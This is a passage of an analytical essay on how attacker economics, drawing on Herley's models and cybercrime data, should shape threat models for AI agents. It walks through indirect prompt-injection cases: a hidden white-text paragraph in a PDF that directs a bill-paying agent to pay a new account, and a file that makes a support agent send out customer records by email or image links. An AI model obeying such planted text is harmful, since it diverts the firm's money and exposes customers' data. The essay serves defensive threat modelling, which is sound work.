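# How attacker economics should shape threat models for deployed AI agents

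## The choice a deployer faces and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account, a code interpreter or a payment service, with little supervision of each step. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives a similar one in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. A deployment is one agent in use, with its particular permissions, accounts, inputs and users. The deployer is the person or organization that put the agent into use.

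Agents read material written by strangers and take actions with real effects, so every deployer has to decide which attackers to plan for. Some attackers try something easy on everyone they can reach, while others pick a victim and keep trying. Defences that work well enough against casual attackers may fail against persistent ones, and defences that stop persistent attackers tend to make an agent less useful. Economics matters here because an attacker who wants money must earn more than the attacks cost, which limits who is worth attacking.

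### An agent that reads email and pays bills

A small building firm might give an agent access to its shared inbox and bank account, with a standing instruction to pay supplier invoices as they fall due. Each morning the agent opens the new messages, reads the attachments, matches invoices to orders and sends the payments. One morning a PDF arrives from an unknown sender. A person who opened it would see a brochure for roofing tiles. The file also contains a paragraph in white type on a white page, stating that the firm's timber supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to send the outstanding balance to a new account today, then archive the message.

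The software that extracts text from the PDF ignores colour, so the paragraph reaches the model along with the rest of the brochure. If the model treats the paragraph as instructions, it calls the payment tool with the new account number. To the bank, the transfer looks like any other from that customer. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the bank's software.

This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that an attacker has supplied and obeys it as an instruction. The text or file that carries the attack is the payload. The Frontier Model Forum separates direct injection, where a user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text sits in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The building firm's case is indirect. The Forum gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction that makes an agent collect sensitive messages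 and forward them to the sender. That theft requires an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, and an ordinary email assistant does all three.

Agents with this kind of reach became mass consumer products in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse browses the web, sends email and books travel. Its most common use is shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. The number of accounts set up overstates regular use. A quarter of adopters use Muse daily, and The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch showing that just over 3 million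 people gave it at least one prompt a week.

OpenAI's rival agents, dots, run continuously, each on its own computer, and work across whatever apps the user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). On December 2 the company extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, and it has switched them on by default for Enterprise customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Subscribers in the US can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and dots will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). The wallet keeps card details away from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Logins are controlled less strictly than purchases, because a user approves a dot's sign-in to a website once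 and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that large US banks have also found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, usually because the customer handed over a username and password in breach of the bank's rules. Many of the banks cannot tell whether the user directed what the agent did. Several now restrict such agents, and their executives worry most about customers who have also authorized an agent to buy things or move funds.

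### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of the email as a single sequence of text, with markers showing where each begins. Nothing in the computation forces the model to treat the text after one marker as commands and the text after another as data. Developers train models to rank the deployer's and the user's instructions above text from third parties. This training helps, but it produces only a tendency learned from examples, and an attacker can look for wording that the examples did not cover.

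Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the contents of the surname field. Current language models have no such separation internally. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent, also makes the comparison with code injection and concludes that existing defences can reduce the probability of a successful injection but cannot eliminate it. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI concedes the protections in dots reduce the risk from hidden instructions on web pages but do not remove it.

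The building firm wants its agent to act on what the emails contain, because the amount, due date and account number all come from documents other people wrote. "Please pay $4,200 to this account by Friday" is both data and a request, so a filter that removed every request from incoming mail would leave the agent with nothing to do.

### Threat models and the attackers in them

A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what the deployer must protect. Van hamme and colleagues build one by listing the assets in a deployment (customer records, credentials, connections to other systems) and asking what harm would follow if each one leaked, changed or became unavailable. They keep only the attackers who have a credible motive and a way in. For each serious harm, they work backwards through the steps such an attacker would need, estimate how likely those steps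 are to succeed, and combine that likelihood with the impact to get a risk rating. The likelihoods depend on who is attacking, so neither they nor the risk ratings account for an attacker left out at the start.

The threat model entry most often disputed is the attacker who wants to compromise this deployment in particular. A deployer can assume that it will face only opportunistic attacks, which hit whoever is vulnerable and involve no effort directed at a particular victim. Or it can assume a targeted attack, in which a determined attacker has chosen this deployer and will work to compromise it.

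For the building firm, the opportunistic case is a roofing-tile PDF that went to 100,000 addresses. The sender does not know that the firm exists. If the agent ignores the hidden paragraph, nothing further happens. In the targeted case, the attacker has learned that the firm pays its bills through an agent, and which product it uses. They subscribe to the same product, set up a mock inbox and rehearse. They look up the timber supplier's name and the usual size of its invoices. When a message fails, they write another to get around whatever stopped the last one. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence it meets.

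People often run this distinction together with another one, between unskilled and skilled attackers. The two are independent, and all four combinations occur to anyone who thinks about the building firm for long:

| | Little skill | Much skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Opportunistic** | A hidden paragraph copied from a forum and mailed to a bought list of addresses | A payload refined for weeks against a popular agent product, then planted wherever copies of that product may read it |
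| **Targeted** | A customer with a grudge who hides instructions in an email to one firm | A team that rehearses against a replica of one firm's agent, with real supplier names |

Confusing the two distinctions leads to two opposite mistakes. A deployer who takes "opportunistic" to mean "crude" may test an agent only against a collection of old, well-known payloads. But an opportunistic attacker has reason to put effort into a payload that works on every copy of a widely used agent, and may well adapt it to that product's defences, because the same payload can be used against all of the product's users. The other mistake is to assume that every targeted attacker is as capable as a spy agency. In the case that Van hamme and colleagues work through in most detail, the attacker is a dishonest customer of a small booking platform, whom they rate as low in capability. This attacker needs little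 more than a convincing message. The customer writes to the support address, as any customer may, and attaches a file with hidden instructions telling the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out.

### Measured resistance and worst-case guarantees

Deployers can have two kinds of evidence that an agent is safe. One is an attack success rate, which testers measure by sending the agent a set of payloads and counting the fraction that make it do what the attacker wants. The other is a worst-case guarantee that, under stated assumptions, a given harm cannot occur whatever the attacker writes.

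How much a low success rate should reassure a deployer depends on who is attacking. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds against the building firm's agent. A single stray PDF then has a 1 percent chance of costing the firm money. If an attacker makes *k* attempts, each succeeding independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after a hundred and 95 percent after three hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A message that failed yesterday will probably fail again today, which helps the firm, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which increases the firm's risk. The rate also applies only to the agent and payloads tested, so it doesn't cover payloads that nobody had thought of at the time.

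A guarantee comes from a control outside the model's judgement. The building firm could have its payment software refuse any transfer to an account that the owner has not entered by hand. Then, even if the hidden paragraph persuades the model, the money does not go to the new account. This guarantee assumes that the payment software works as intended and that the agent cannot edit the list of approved accounts, and it covers only one harm. The agent might still overpay a supplier on the list or forward the contents of the inbox to a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum draws the underlying distinction between deterministic controls, such as fixed limits on which tools and data an agent can reach, and probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag suspicious text. Asking a person to confirm each payment falls between the two, since users who see many such requests may click through without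 reading.

A deployer can easily block one route and leave the harm possible. In the booking-platform case, Van hamme and colleagues first cut off network access from the container in which the agent runs commands. The risk score stayed at 9, the top of their scale, because the agent could still send the records by email or put them into the address of an image that the owner's chat app would fetch automatically. The score fell to 3 only after they added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on links in the agent's replies. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements. The final configuration limits what a successful injection can achieve, but they still rate the injection itself as highly likely to succeed, because reading customers' email is the agent's job.

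Such restrictions make an agent less useful. If it can pay only a fixed list of payees, for example, the owner has to add each new supplier. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a product with a stricter version of this tradeoff. Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules to switch off features through which an injected instruction could carry data out of a conversation. Users lose live web access, Deep Research, live connections to other services and file downloads. They also lose Agent Mode, so they give up the agent itself. OpenAI recommends the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and calls it "not necessary for most users", though since June 2026 it has been extending the option to personal accounts. The recommendation implies a threat model in which most people will not meet an attacker determined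 enough to justify losing these features. The announcement offers no figures to support that judgement.

Being wrong in the other direction costs money. If the payee list takes $5,000 of staff time a year and the agent can reach $200,000, the list pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance that somebody empties the account by more than 2.5 percentage points. The firm knows both dollar amounts but has no obvious way to know the probability, so its assumption about attackers is in effect a guess at that number.

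### The traditional position and the economic objection

Traditionally, computer security has required a system to withstand every possible attack, including attacks its defender has never heard of. The computer scientist Fred Schneider has stated the requirement in nearly those words. Similarly, a standard textbook has a "principle of easiest penetration", under which the defender must expect an intruder to use any available means. Imagine an attacker who tries one attack after another until one succeeds or none are left. Only blocking all of them keeps that attacker out. If the attacker has 100 payloads and an agent resists 99 of them, the attack still succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about what attackers will bother to do, which makes it very attractive to anyone who has seen such assumptions fail.

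The economic objection, made by the security researcher Cormac Herley in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), is that there are too few attackers for most users to have a persistent one each. The internet then had about two billion users, so even a generous estimate of two million attackers would leave a thousand users for every attacker. If most users did each face a persistent attacker, the many people who ignore most security advice would suffer regular harm, and they do not. Herley adds that the traditional standard does not help defenders set priorities. If anything short of complete defence is worthless, then so is almost every individual precaution, and nobody can say which to take first. Textbooks add that protection should be in proportion to value, but Herley finds this too vague to tell a defender what to leave undone. He would start instead from what attacks cost and what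 they earn. Herley acknowledges that the traditional model still holds for targets whose attackers will not give up, and that it would hold for everyone if attacks cost nothing. Because his argument is about whole populations, the owner of the building firm still has to work out whether the firm is one of those targets.

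## How a profit-seeking attacker decides whom to attack

With a thousand internet users for every attacker, attackers have to choose whom to spend effort on. Herley's models describe how someone who wants only money would make that choice. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* begins with a condition that any business has to meet, which is that average takings must exceed average cost:

E{G} > C

Here E{G} is the average amount the attacker takes per attack, including failed attacks. C is the average cost per attack, including finding the victim, breaking in, and turning access into money. An attacker who takes $2,000 from one firm and nothing from the next 99 averages $20 per attack, and loses money if each attack costs $50.

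The condition would not limit an attacker whose target was infinitely valuable or whose attacks were free, but Herley argues that ordinary criminals are never in that position. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. A script may find dozens of victims in a day at little cost, but it won't necessarily find dozens more the next day.

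### Costs that scale and costs that do not

Herley divides attacks by how their total cost grows. If C(N) is the total cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when

C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

so that doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the bill. Phishing works this way. Once an attacker has the infrastructure, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Viruses are scalable too, as are web pages that infect the browsers of people who visit them.

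In a non-scalable attack, total cost is proportional to N, because each victim takes separate work. To guess a password based on the name of someone's dog, an attacker first has to find out the name. In the "stuck in London" scam, a criminal takes over an account and writes to the owner's friends, pretending to be stranded and short of money, and each conversation takes time. Some frauds start as one type and turn into the other. In the advance-fee scam, a stranger emails millions of people at almost no cost, promising a share of a fortune, but someone then has to correspond with everybody who replies.

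Herley points out that most *types* of attack are not scalable, although most of the attacks people notice are. Scalable attacks also lead to better defences and more competition, because a message that reaches millions of people also reaches security companies and rival criminals.

A payload written to attack AI agents is still scalable if it took three weeks to write, as long as the attacker can email it unchanged to 100,000 addresses. Rehearsing an attack against a replica of one firm's inbox is non-scalable, because the attacker would need a new replica for the next firm.

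Defenders can sometimes turn a scalable attack into a non-scalable one. Herley's example is address space layout randomization, in which an operating system shuffles the positions of programs in memory so that an exploit written for one machine tends to fail on another. A small charge for each email would have a similar effect on spam.

### How many people an hour of effort can reach

Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), uses a real spam campaign to compare the reach of mass and targeted attacks. The campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800 from 28 sales, or roughly one sale per 12 million recipients. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent one hour on each victim, at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, could reach 386 people, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times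 as many.

The $2,800 was only part of the spammers' income. The researchers who measured the campaign estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of the network of hijacked computers sending it, and that the full pharmacy business took in closer to $7,000 a day. *The Economics of Spam* quotes their estimate along with their warning that extrapolating from such small samples is dangerous. Herley's comparison depends only on the revenue per email, about $0.000008, which would be the same for a larger network. That figure is rough because it is based on just 28 sales.

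A spammer could also try a middle course and personalise each message. That pays only if the extra cost is less than the extra revenue:

C′(N) − C(N) < N(Y′ − Y)V

Y is the yield, meaning the fraction of recipients who pay, V is the average value of a sale, and the primes mark the personalised campaign. To estimate the effect on yield, Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16 percent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 percent for a targeted one, 4.5 times as many. If personalisation raised the pharmacy campaign's yield by the same factor, revenue would rise from $2,800 to $12,600. Spread over 350 million emails, the extra $9,800 is $0.000028 per email, which is the most the attacker could spend on personalising each one without losing money by it. Slides summarising Herley's paper give this limit as $0.00002, apparently the same result truncated to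 one digit. Either amount buys about a hundredth of a second of minimum-wage work, so software would have to do all the personalising.

Even at these figures, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at a cost of $7.25, would profit if one attempt in ten succeeded and brought in $100. Herley allows that a targeted attacker might make up for reaching fewer people with a higher yield, but he expects them to struggle if mass attackers go after the same asset. Mass attackers drive down the price of whatever they steal in bulk, while the targeted attacker's cost per victim stays fixed.

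A targeted attacker has to look for victims worth much more than average. That works only if a few people hold most of the value and an outsider can see who they are. Wealth meets the first condition. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent, which looks too low. If wealth follows a standard Pareto distribution and the richest 1 percent own about a third of it, around 15 percent of people are above the average. Even at 15 percent, a targeted attacker would do better to ignore most of the population.

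### The break-even density

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley models the search for worthwhile victims. A population of N people contains M viable targets, people who are profitable to attack, so the victim density d is M/N. The attacker gains G from attacking a viable target and loses C from attacking anyone else. Here G is the net gain after all costs, whereas G in the profit condition is the amount taken before costs.

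A rich target is viable only if the attacker can also get the money out. Herley counts an attack as a failure if it captures a victim's banking password but cannot move money irreversibly. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the stolen funds and send them on by a route the bank cannot reverse. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Similarly, the building firm's agent may obey the hidden paragraph and pay the new account, but the attacker gains nothing if the bank recovers the money that afternoon.

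Suppose the attacker goes after everyone. The dN viable targets bring in G each and the other (1 − d)N cost C each, for a total profit of

N[dG − (1 − d)C]

This is positive when dG is greater than (1 − d)C. Collecting the terms in d gives d(G + C) > C, and so

d > C / (G + C)

If an attack costs $50 per firm and brings a net gain of $2,000 when it works, the break-even density is 50/2,050, or one viable firm in 41. An attacker who tries 41 firms and finds one viable gains $2,000 from it, loses $50 on each of the other 40, and breaks even. If only one firm in 100 is viable, the attacker loses an average of $2,950 per hundred attacks. Picking firms at random doesn't help, since the average return per attack is the same as from attacking all of them. At that density, the net gain would have to be $4,950, or 99 times the cost, for indiscriminate attacks to break even.

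The building firm could therefore be a viable target, with an agent that would fall for the attack and a bank that would not recover the money. It would still be a poor prospect for an attacker who can't tell it apart from 99 firms that would pay nothing.

### The attacker's false positives

Attackers can do better than choosing at random by looking for signs that someone is worth attacking. Herley supposes that the attacker combines everything observable about a person, such as address, employer and types of account, into a single score, and attacks everyone who scores above some threshold. The attacker can then waste effort on a target that yields nothing (a false positive) or leave a viable target alone (a false negative).

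The true positive rate, *tp*, is the fraction of viable targets that the attacker attacks, and the false positive rate, *fp*, is the fraction of non-viable targets that the attacker attacks. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *tp* against *fp* for every possible threshold. It climbs steeply at first, because the people with the highest scores are mostly viable, and then flattens as the attacker moves down the list. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen viable target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable one. It is 0.5 if the score does no better than chance and 1 if every viable target scores higher than every non-viable one.

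With a score to go by, the attacker's expected profit is

N[d·*tp*·G − (1 − d)·*fp*·C]

and it is highest at the point on the curve where

slope = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

At that point, lowering the threshold slightly would gain the attacker as much from extra viable targets as the extra false positives would cost. Lowering it further would still add viable targets, but with so many false positives that pursuing them would lose money. An attacker who understands this will knowingly leave some viable targets alone.

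As d falls, the required slope rises, so the attacker moves towards the steep left-hand end of the curve, where both *tp* and *fp* are small. The table applies Herley's formulas to the $50 attack to show how quickly this happens. It assumes 100,000 firms, a net gain of $2,000, and a score that ranks a viable firm above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. It also uses Herley's assumption that scores follow a bell curve in each group.

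| Viable firms in 100,000 | Share of viable firms attacked | Viable firms attacked | Non-viable firms attacked | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 658 | 7,900 | $920,000 |
| 100 | 19% | 19 | 366 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.16 | 4 | $130 |

Only the number of viable firms changes from row to row; the cost of an attack, the gain from it and the attacker's ability to judge targets stay the same. The first tenfold drop reduces the number of victims by a factor of 34, and the second by a factor of about 120. In the last row, a viable firm has a better than 98 percent chance of escaping, even though it hasn't improved its defences. The effect is stronger at still lower densities. Herley calculates that when a success pays 100 times the cost of an attack, going from one viable target in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

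### Why rare victims are hard to find

Low base rates make viable targets hard to identify. Suppose that when one person in a hundred is viable, someone who matches an attacker's set of clues has a 90 percent chance of being viable. If only one person in 100,000 is viable, almost everyone who matches the same clues will not be. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the new probability as 0.09 percent, using an approximation that breaks down when the starting probability, here 90 percent, is high. Bayes's theorem without the approximation gives about 0.9 percent, or one success in 113 attempts. That is ten times better for the attacker, but at $50 an attempt each success would still cost more than $5,600.

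Herley also calculates that if one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find features that are about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. By comparison, mammograms flag about 94 percent of cancers and 6.5 percent of healthy patients, a ratio of only 14.5, even though doctors had decades of research and many confirmed cases to work with. The ratio for decisions to remove an appendix is about 8.

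A criminal has far less data to learn from. Building an accurate score takes many examples of viable victims, but when viable victims are rare, the attacker needs an accurate score to find enough of them. Herley calls this a Catch-22. Rivals have no reason to share what they know. A more accurate score would let an attacker profitably attack many more viable victims. In Herley's example, 2,000 of 200 million people are viable, and an attack pays 100 times its cost. An attacker whose score ranks a viable victim above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time would profitably attack about four of the 2,000. At 95 percent the number is about 70, and at 99 percent about 640.

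Overconfidence also costs attackers money. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of victims by a factor of ten and the gain by a factor of five, and mistakes a 90 percent score for a 99 percent one. The attacker gets about one seven-thousandth of the return they expected.

The title of the 2012 paper refers to scammers who get potential victims to sort themselves by gullibility. About half of the advance-fee scam emails in one online collection mention Nigeria, and another third mention some other West African country, although the story is so well known that most people laugh at it. The scammer's main expense is dealing with replies. A more believable email would attract more of them, mostly from people who would recognize the scam before they paid. The absurd version drives those people away at the start and leaves the scammer with the most gullible. Herley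 infers this from the economics and does not report asking any scammers.

He suggests that defenders exploit the same sensitivity by adding targets that look viable but are not. A bank could create phantom accounts that only waste an attacker's time, and some volunteers already answer scam emails for this purpose. Each decoy lowers the share of apparent victims who are real.

Variety among victims helps in a similar way. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker whose single method works on every viable target in a population would profitably attack 34 percent of them. If the same people are vulnerable to 20 different methods, with a twentieth of them open to each, the attacker reaches only about 2 percent, because the viable targets for each method are too sparse in the population for many attacks to be profitable.

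### Why a mass attacker faces everyone's defences at once

The calculations so far concern attackers who pay for each attempt. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley examine attackers who target whole populations, to explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm. In one survey they cite, about 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet the estimates available to them put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5 percent.

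Security specialists often describe a defence as only as strong as its weakest link. For an attacker who has already picked a victim, this is correct. The attacker compares all the ways in and takes the one with the best chance of success for its cost. A mass attacker works the other way round, choosing a method first and then trying it on everyone. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from method *k* is

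U(*k*) = (1 − S) × Σ *p*ᵢ(*k*)Gᵢ − C(N, *k*)

Here *p*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability that the method works on person *i*, which falls as that person puts more effort into resisting it. Gᵢ is what the attacker would take from that person before costs, S is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the theft, and C(N, *k*) is the total cost of trying the method on N people. The attacker chooses the method with the highest expected profit. One careless person adds a single term to a sum over thousands or millions of people, so that person has almost no influence on whether anybody launches the attack.

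Suppose, with invented numbers, that the roofing-tile PDF costs $1,000 to prepare and send to 100,000 firms, that each agent that obeys it sends the attacker $500, and that banks stop or reverse nine in ten of these transfers. Each obedient agent is then worth $50 to the attacker on average, so the attacker needs more than 20 of them to make a profit. If only 15 of the firms have an agent that would obey, the campaign loses money. An attacker who knows this won't send the PDF, so those 15 firms aren't attacked even though their agents are vulnerable.

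Florêncio and Herley consider a similar attack that guesses people's banking passwords from their dogs' names. Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, that software can find the dog's name for 1 percent of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people investigated. The attack is also easy enough for many criminals to try. If 100 of them do, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, the average return to each attacker is $0.000001 per person investigated, which is too little to cover the expense of looking up the dogs' names.

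People who use their dog's name as a password are in effect free-riding on everyone who doesn't. Florêncio and Herley conclude that users can all be careless without much harm as long as they are careless in different ways, though they don't recommend carelessness.

The service provider's contribution works differently, because a bank may run several checks on a transfer and the thief fails if any one catches the fraud. The factor (1 − S) also multiplies the takings from every method of attack, so better fraud detection protects careful and careless customers alike, whereas a customer's efforts to resist phishing do nothing against the other methods. Florêncio and Herley suggest that improving fraud detection may be a better investment for a bank than helping customers avoid compromise.

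Popular AI agents weaken some of this protection. People choose their own bad passwords, but a million customers of one agent product run copies of the same model. Every copy shares any weakness in that model, so *p*ᵢ(*k*) for an attack that exploits it is similar for all customers and depends mostly on what the developer has done. Outcomes still vary between customers because their permissions and payment limits differ. Growth in the number of users can also make an attack profitable. In the PDF example, 15 obedient agents were too few to cover the cost of the campaign, but if ten times as many firms adopted the same product, there would be 150, and the attacker would clear $6,500.

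### Where the models stop applying

Herley and Florêncio's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* excludes attackers who know the victim or who act from revenge, curiosity or a wish for fame. It also excludes advanced persistent threats, which are long campaigns by capable groups against chosen organizations, and any attacker who values the victim's assets at more than their market price. A former employee who wants to hurt the building firm may be satisfied with a week of chaos in its accounts, even if the bank returns every dollar. The density of viable firms does not matter to this attacker, who is interested in only one firm.

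The 2011 paper also concerns consumers, not companies, and assumes that criminals run a negligible risk of arrest. The building firm falls somewhere between the two groups, with more money in its account than most households and probably no security staff. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an earlier version of the 2014 article, Herley calls the traditional requirement to block every attack "appropriate in high-assurance settings", where the defender cannot accept even one successful attack.

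When the possible gain G is very large, Herley expects real attackers to be more cautious than the formula C/(G + C) suggests. He argues that most would run out of money before they could benefit from attacking everybody, even though a large enough G makes the break-even density as small as one likes. If a success pays 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, an attacker following the most profitable strategy may succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. At $20 an attempt, someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60 percent chance of spending it all without finding a victim. After 500 failures, an attacker also can't tell whether they have been unlucky or their plan is bad. This argument applies much less to a rich criminal group or a government, which can absorb a long run of failures.

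The models are hardest to apply when costs are near zero. If C is zero, false positives cost nothing, and a single viable victim anywhere makes it worth attacking everyone. Herley's papers differ somewhat on whether this ever happens. In 2012 he gave spam as an example of an attack that costs approximately nothing, while in 2014 he argued that cost is never zero and is the main limit on attackers. The two positions are compatible if most of the cost comes after the message is sent, from work such as answering replies and recruiting mules. In that case, much of the protection depends on that work remaining expensive. While C is small compared with G, the break-even density falls almost in proportion to C, so a technology that made the follow-up work ten times cheaper would make attacks worthwhile at about a tenth of the density.

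The models also assume that attackers can't easily tell which targets are viable. A firm that announces on its website that an AI agent now handles all its invoices, and names the product, makes it easier for attackers to tell whether it is one.

Within these limits, Herley concludes that everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, because those reach everyone. He would give the lowest priority to non-scalable attacks where the attacker cannot recognise a viable target, where viable targets are very rare, or where the proceeds are hard to cash out. An example is spying on a screen or keyboard from nearby, which he guesses would be worth the effort for perhaps one device in 100,000. He expects defenders to make some mistakes and to discover certain profitable niches only after criminals have found them. When there is clear evidence that attackers are making money from a category of target,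 such as small businesses in the United States, he thinks its members should add further protection.

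## What cybercrime data show about attackers' choices

If attackers weigh costs as Herley supposes, they should leave most known weaknesses unused and give individual attention only to victims with a lot to lose. Records of real attacks support the first prediction well. They broadly support the second, but since Herley wrote, criminals have found many more victims worth individual attention, most of them organizations.

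### Most published weaknesses go unused

Publicly known software flaws are usually listed in a shared catalogue called the CVE list. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared this list with attacks that network sensors and honeypots (decoy machines that exist to attract attackers) recorded between July 2016 and December 2022. The records showed attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4 percent. An earlier study by Jacobs, Romanosky and other colleagues put the share at about 5 percent for flaws published from 2009 to 2018. The true share must be higher, because sensors miss attacks they aren't programmed to recognise, and an exploit used once against one ministry will probably never reach a honeypot. But even if the sensors missed half of the exploited flaws, attackers would not have tried to exploit 87 percent of those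 published.

*The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2017) argues that mass attackers put off writing new exploits because each reliable one has a large fixed cost. An attacker whose exploit already works on most machines gains little from a second, which would bring in extra money only from machines whose owners have fixed the first flaw, so it makes sense to wait until enough owners have fixed it. The model predicts that mass attackers will use about one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on about two million attack records from Symantec's security software, and the data fitted all three. The records are more than a decade old and cover only mass attacks, so they don't show what a spy agency would do.

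Attackers still reuse what works, but some now also invest in new exploits. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response business, reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software before SAP released a fix in April 2025. Six more groups started afterwards, when the flaw was public and many companies had not yet installed the fix. However, the flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix existed. These flaws were in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft server software that holds large organizations' financial records and internal documents, so attackers can earn back the cost of a new exploit.

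In 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working iPhone zero-day and up to $3 million for one in the Chrome browser, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* They point out that attackers can often reach the same goal more cheaply with a known flaw, a stolen password or a persuasive phone call.

The work-averse attacker depends on victims who are slow to patch. The developer of a hosted AI agent can update every customer's copy on the same day, so a payload that exploits a shared weakness may stop working everywhere at once. Attackers of these agents will probably have to write new payloads more often than the Symantec records suggest, or move on to something else.

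### How intrusions begin

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report pools breach data from many contributors. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, while the share that began with credential abuse fell from 22 to 13 percent, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reported. This was the first time in the series' 19 years that software flaws were the most common way in. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame companies falling behind on patching more than help from AI. If they are right, attackers have not become more ambitious, and an easy method now works in more places. The data also predate the latest AI models, as Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation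 top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

Exploits also ranked first in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 32 percent of the cases where it could tell how the attackers got in. Voice phishing came second at 11 percent. In a typical case, a caller pretends to be a locked-out employee and asks the help desk to reset the password. Email phishing fell from 22 percent of cases in 2022 to 6 percent. A phone call takes up a criminal's time for every victim, so attackers seem to be accepting more work per attempt. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) links the decline of email phishing to better automated filters, which don't stop phone calls. These figures may exaggerate the trend because Mandiant redrew its phishing categories for this edition and its clients are organizations with enough at stake to hire investigators.

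Ransomware gangs combine scale with individual attention. In 30 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15 percent the year before, the gang entered through a foothold that another group had already gained. Dozens of groups specialize in breaking into many organizations by high-volume methods, then selling the access or handing it over. In Herley's terms, scalable attacks identify the vulnerable organizations and the expensive manual work begins only after that, so attackers spend very little on most false positives.

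The median time for the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. That is too little time to study a company's accounts, so any choice among victims has to come later.

### Ransomware moves from computers to companies

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key. Early ransomware infected whatever computers it could reach. WannaCry, in May 2017, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers and initially demanded $300 for each. Its operators collected about $140,000, or less than a dollar per computer. The payment system was poorly designed, but even with a perfect one, a $300 ransom could not have justified spending a day attacking one home user.

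A company loses money every day that its systems are down, and it can pay far more than a household. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, publishes the share of its cases that end in payment and the average amount paid. Multiplying the two gives the average takings per case, including victims who paid nothing:

| Quarter | Share of victims who paid | Average payment | Average takings per case |
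|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $592,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $681,000 | $157,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $357,000 |
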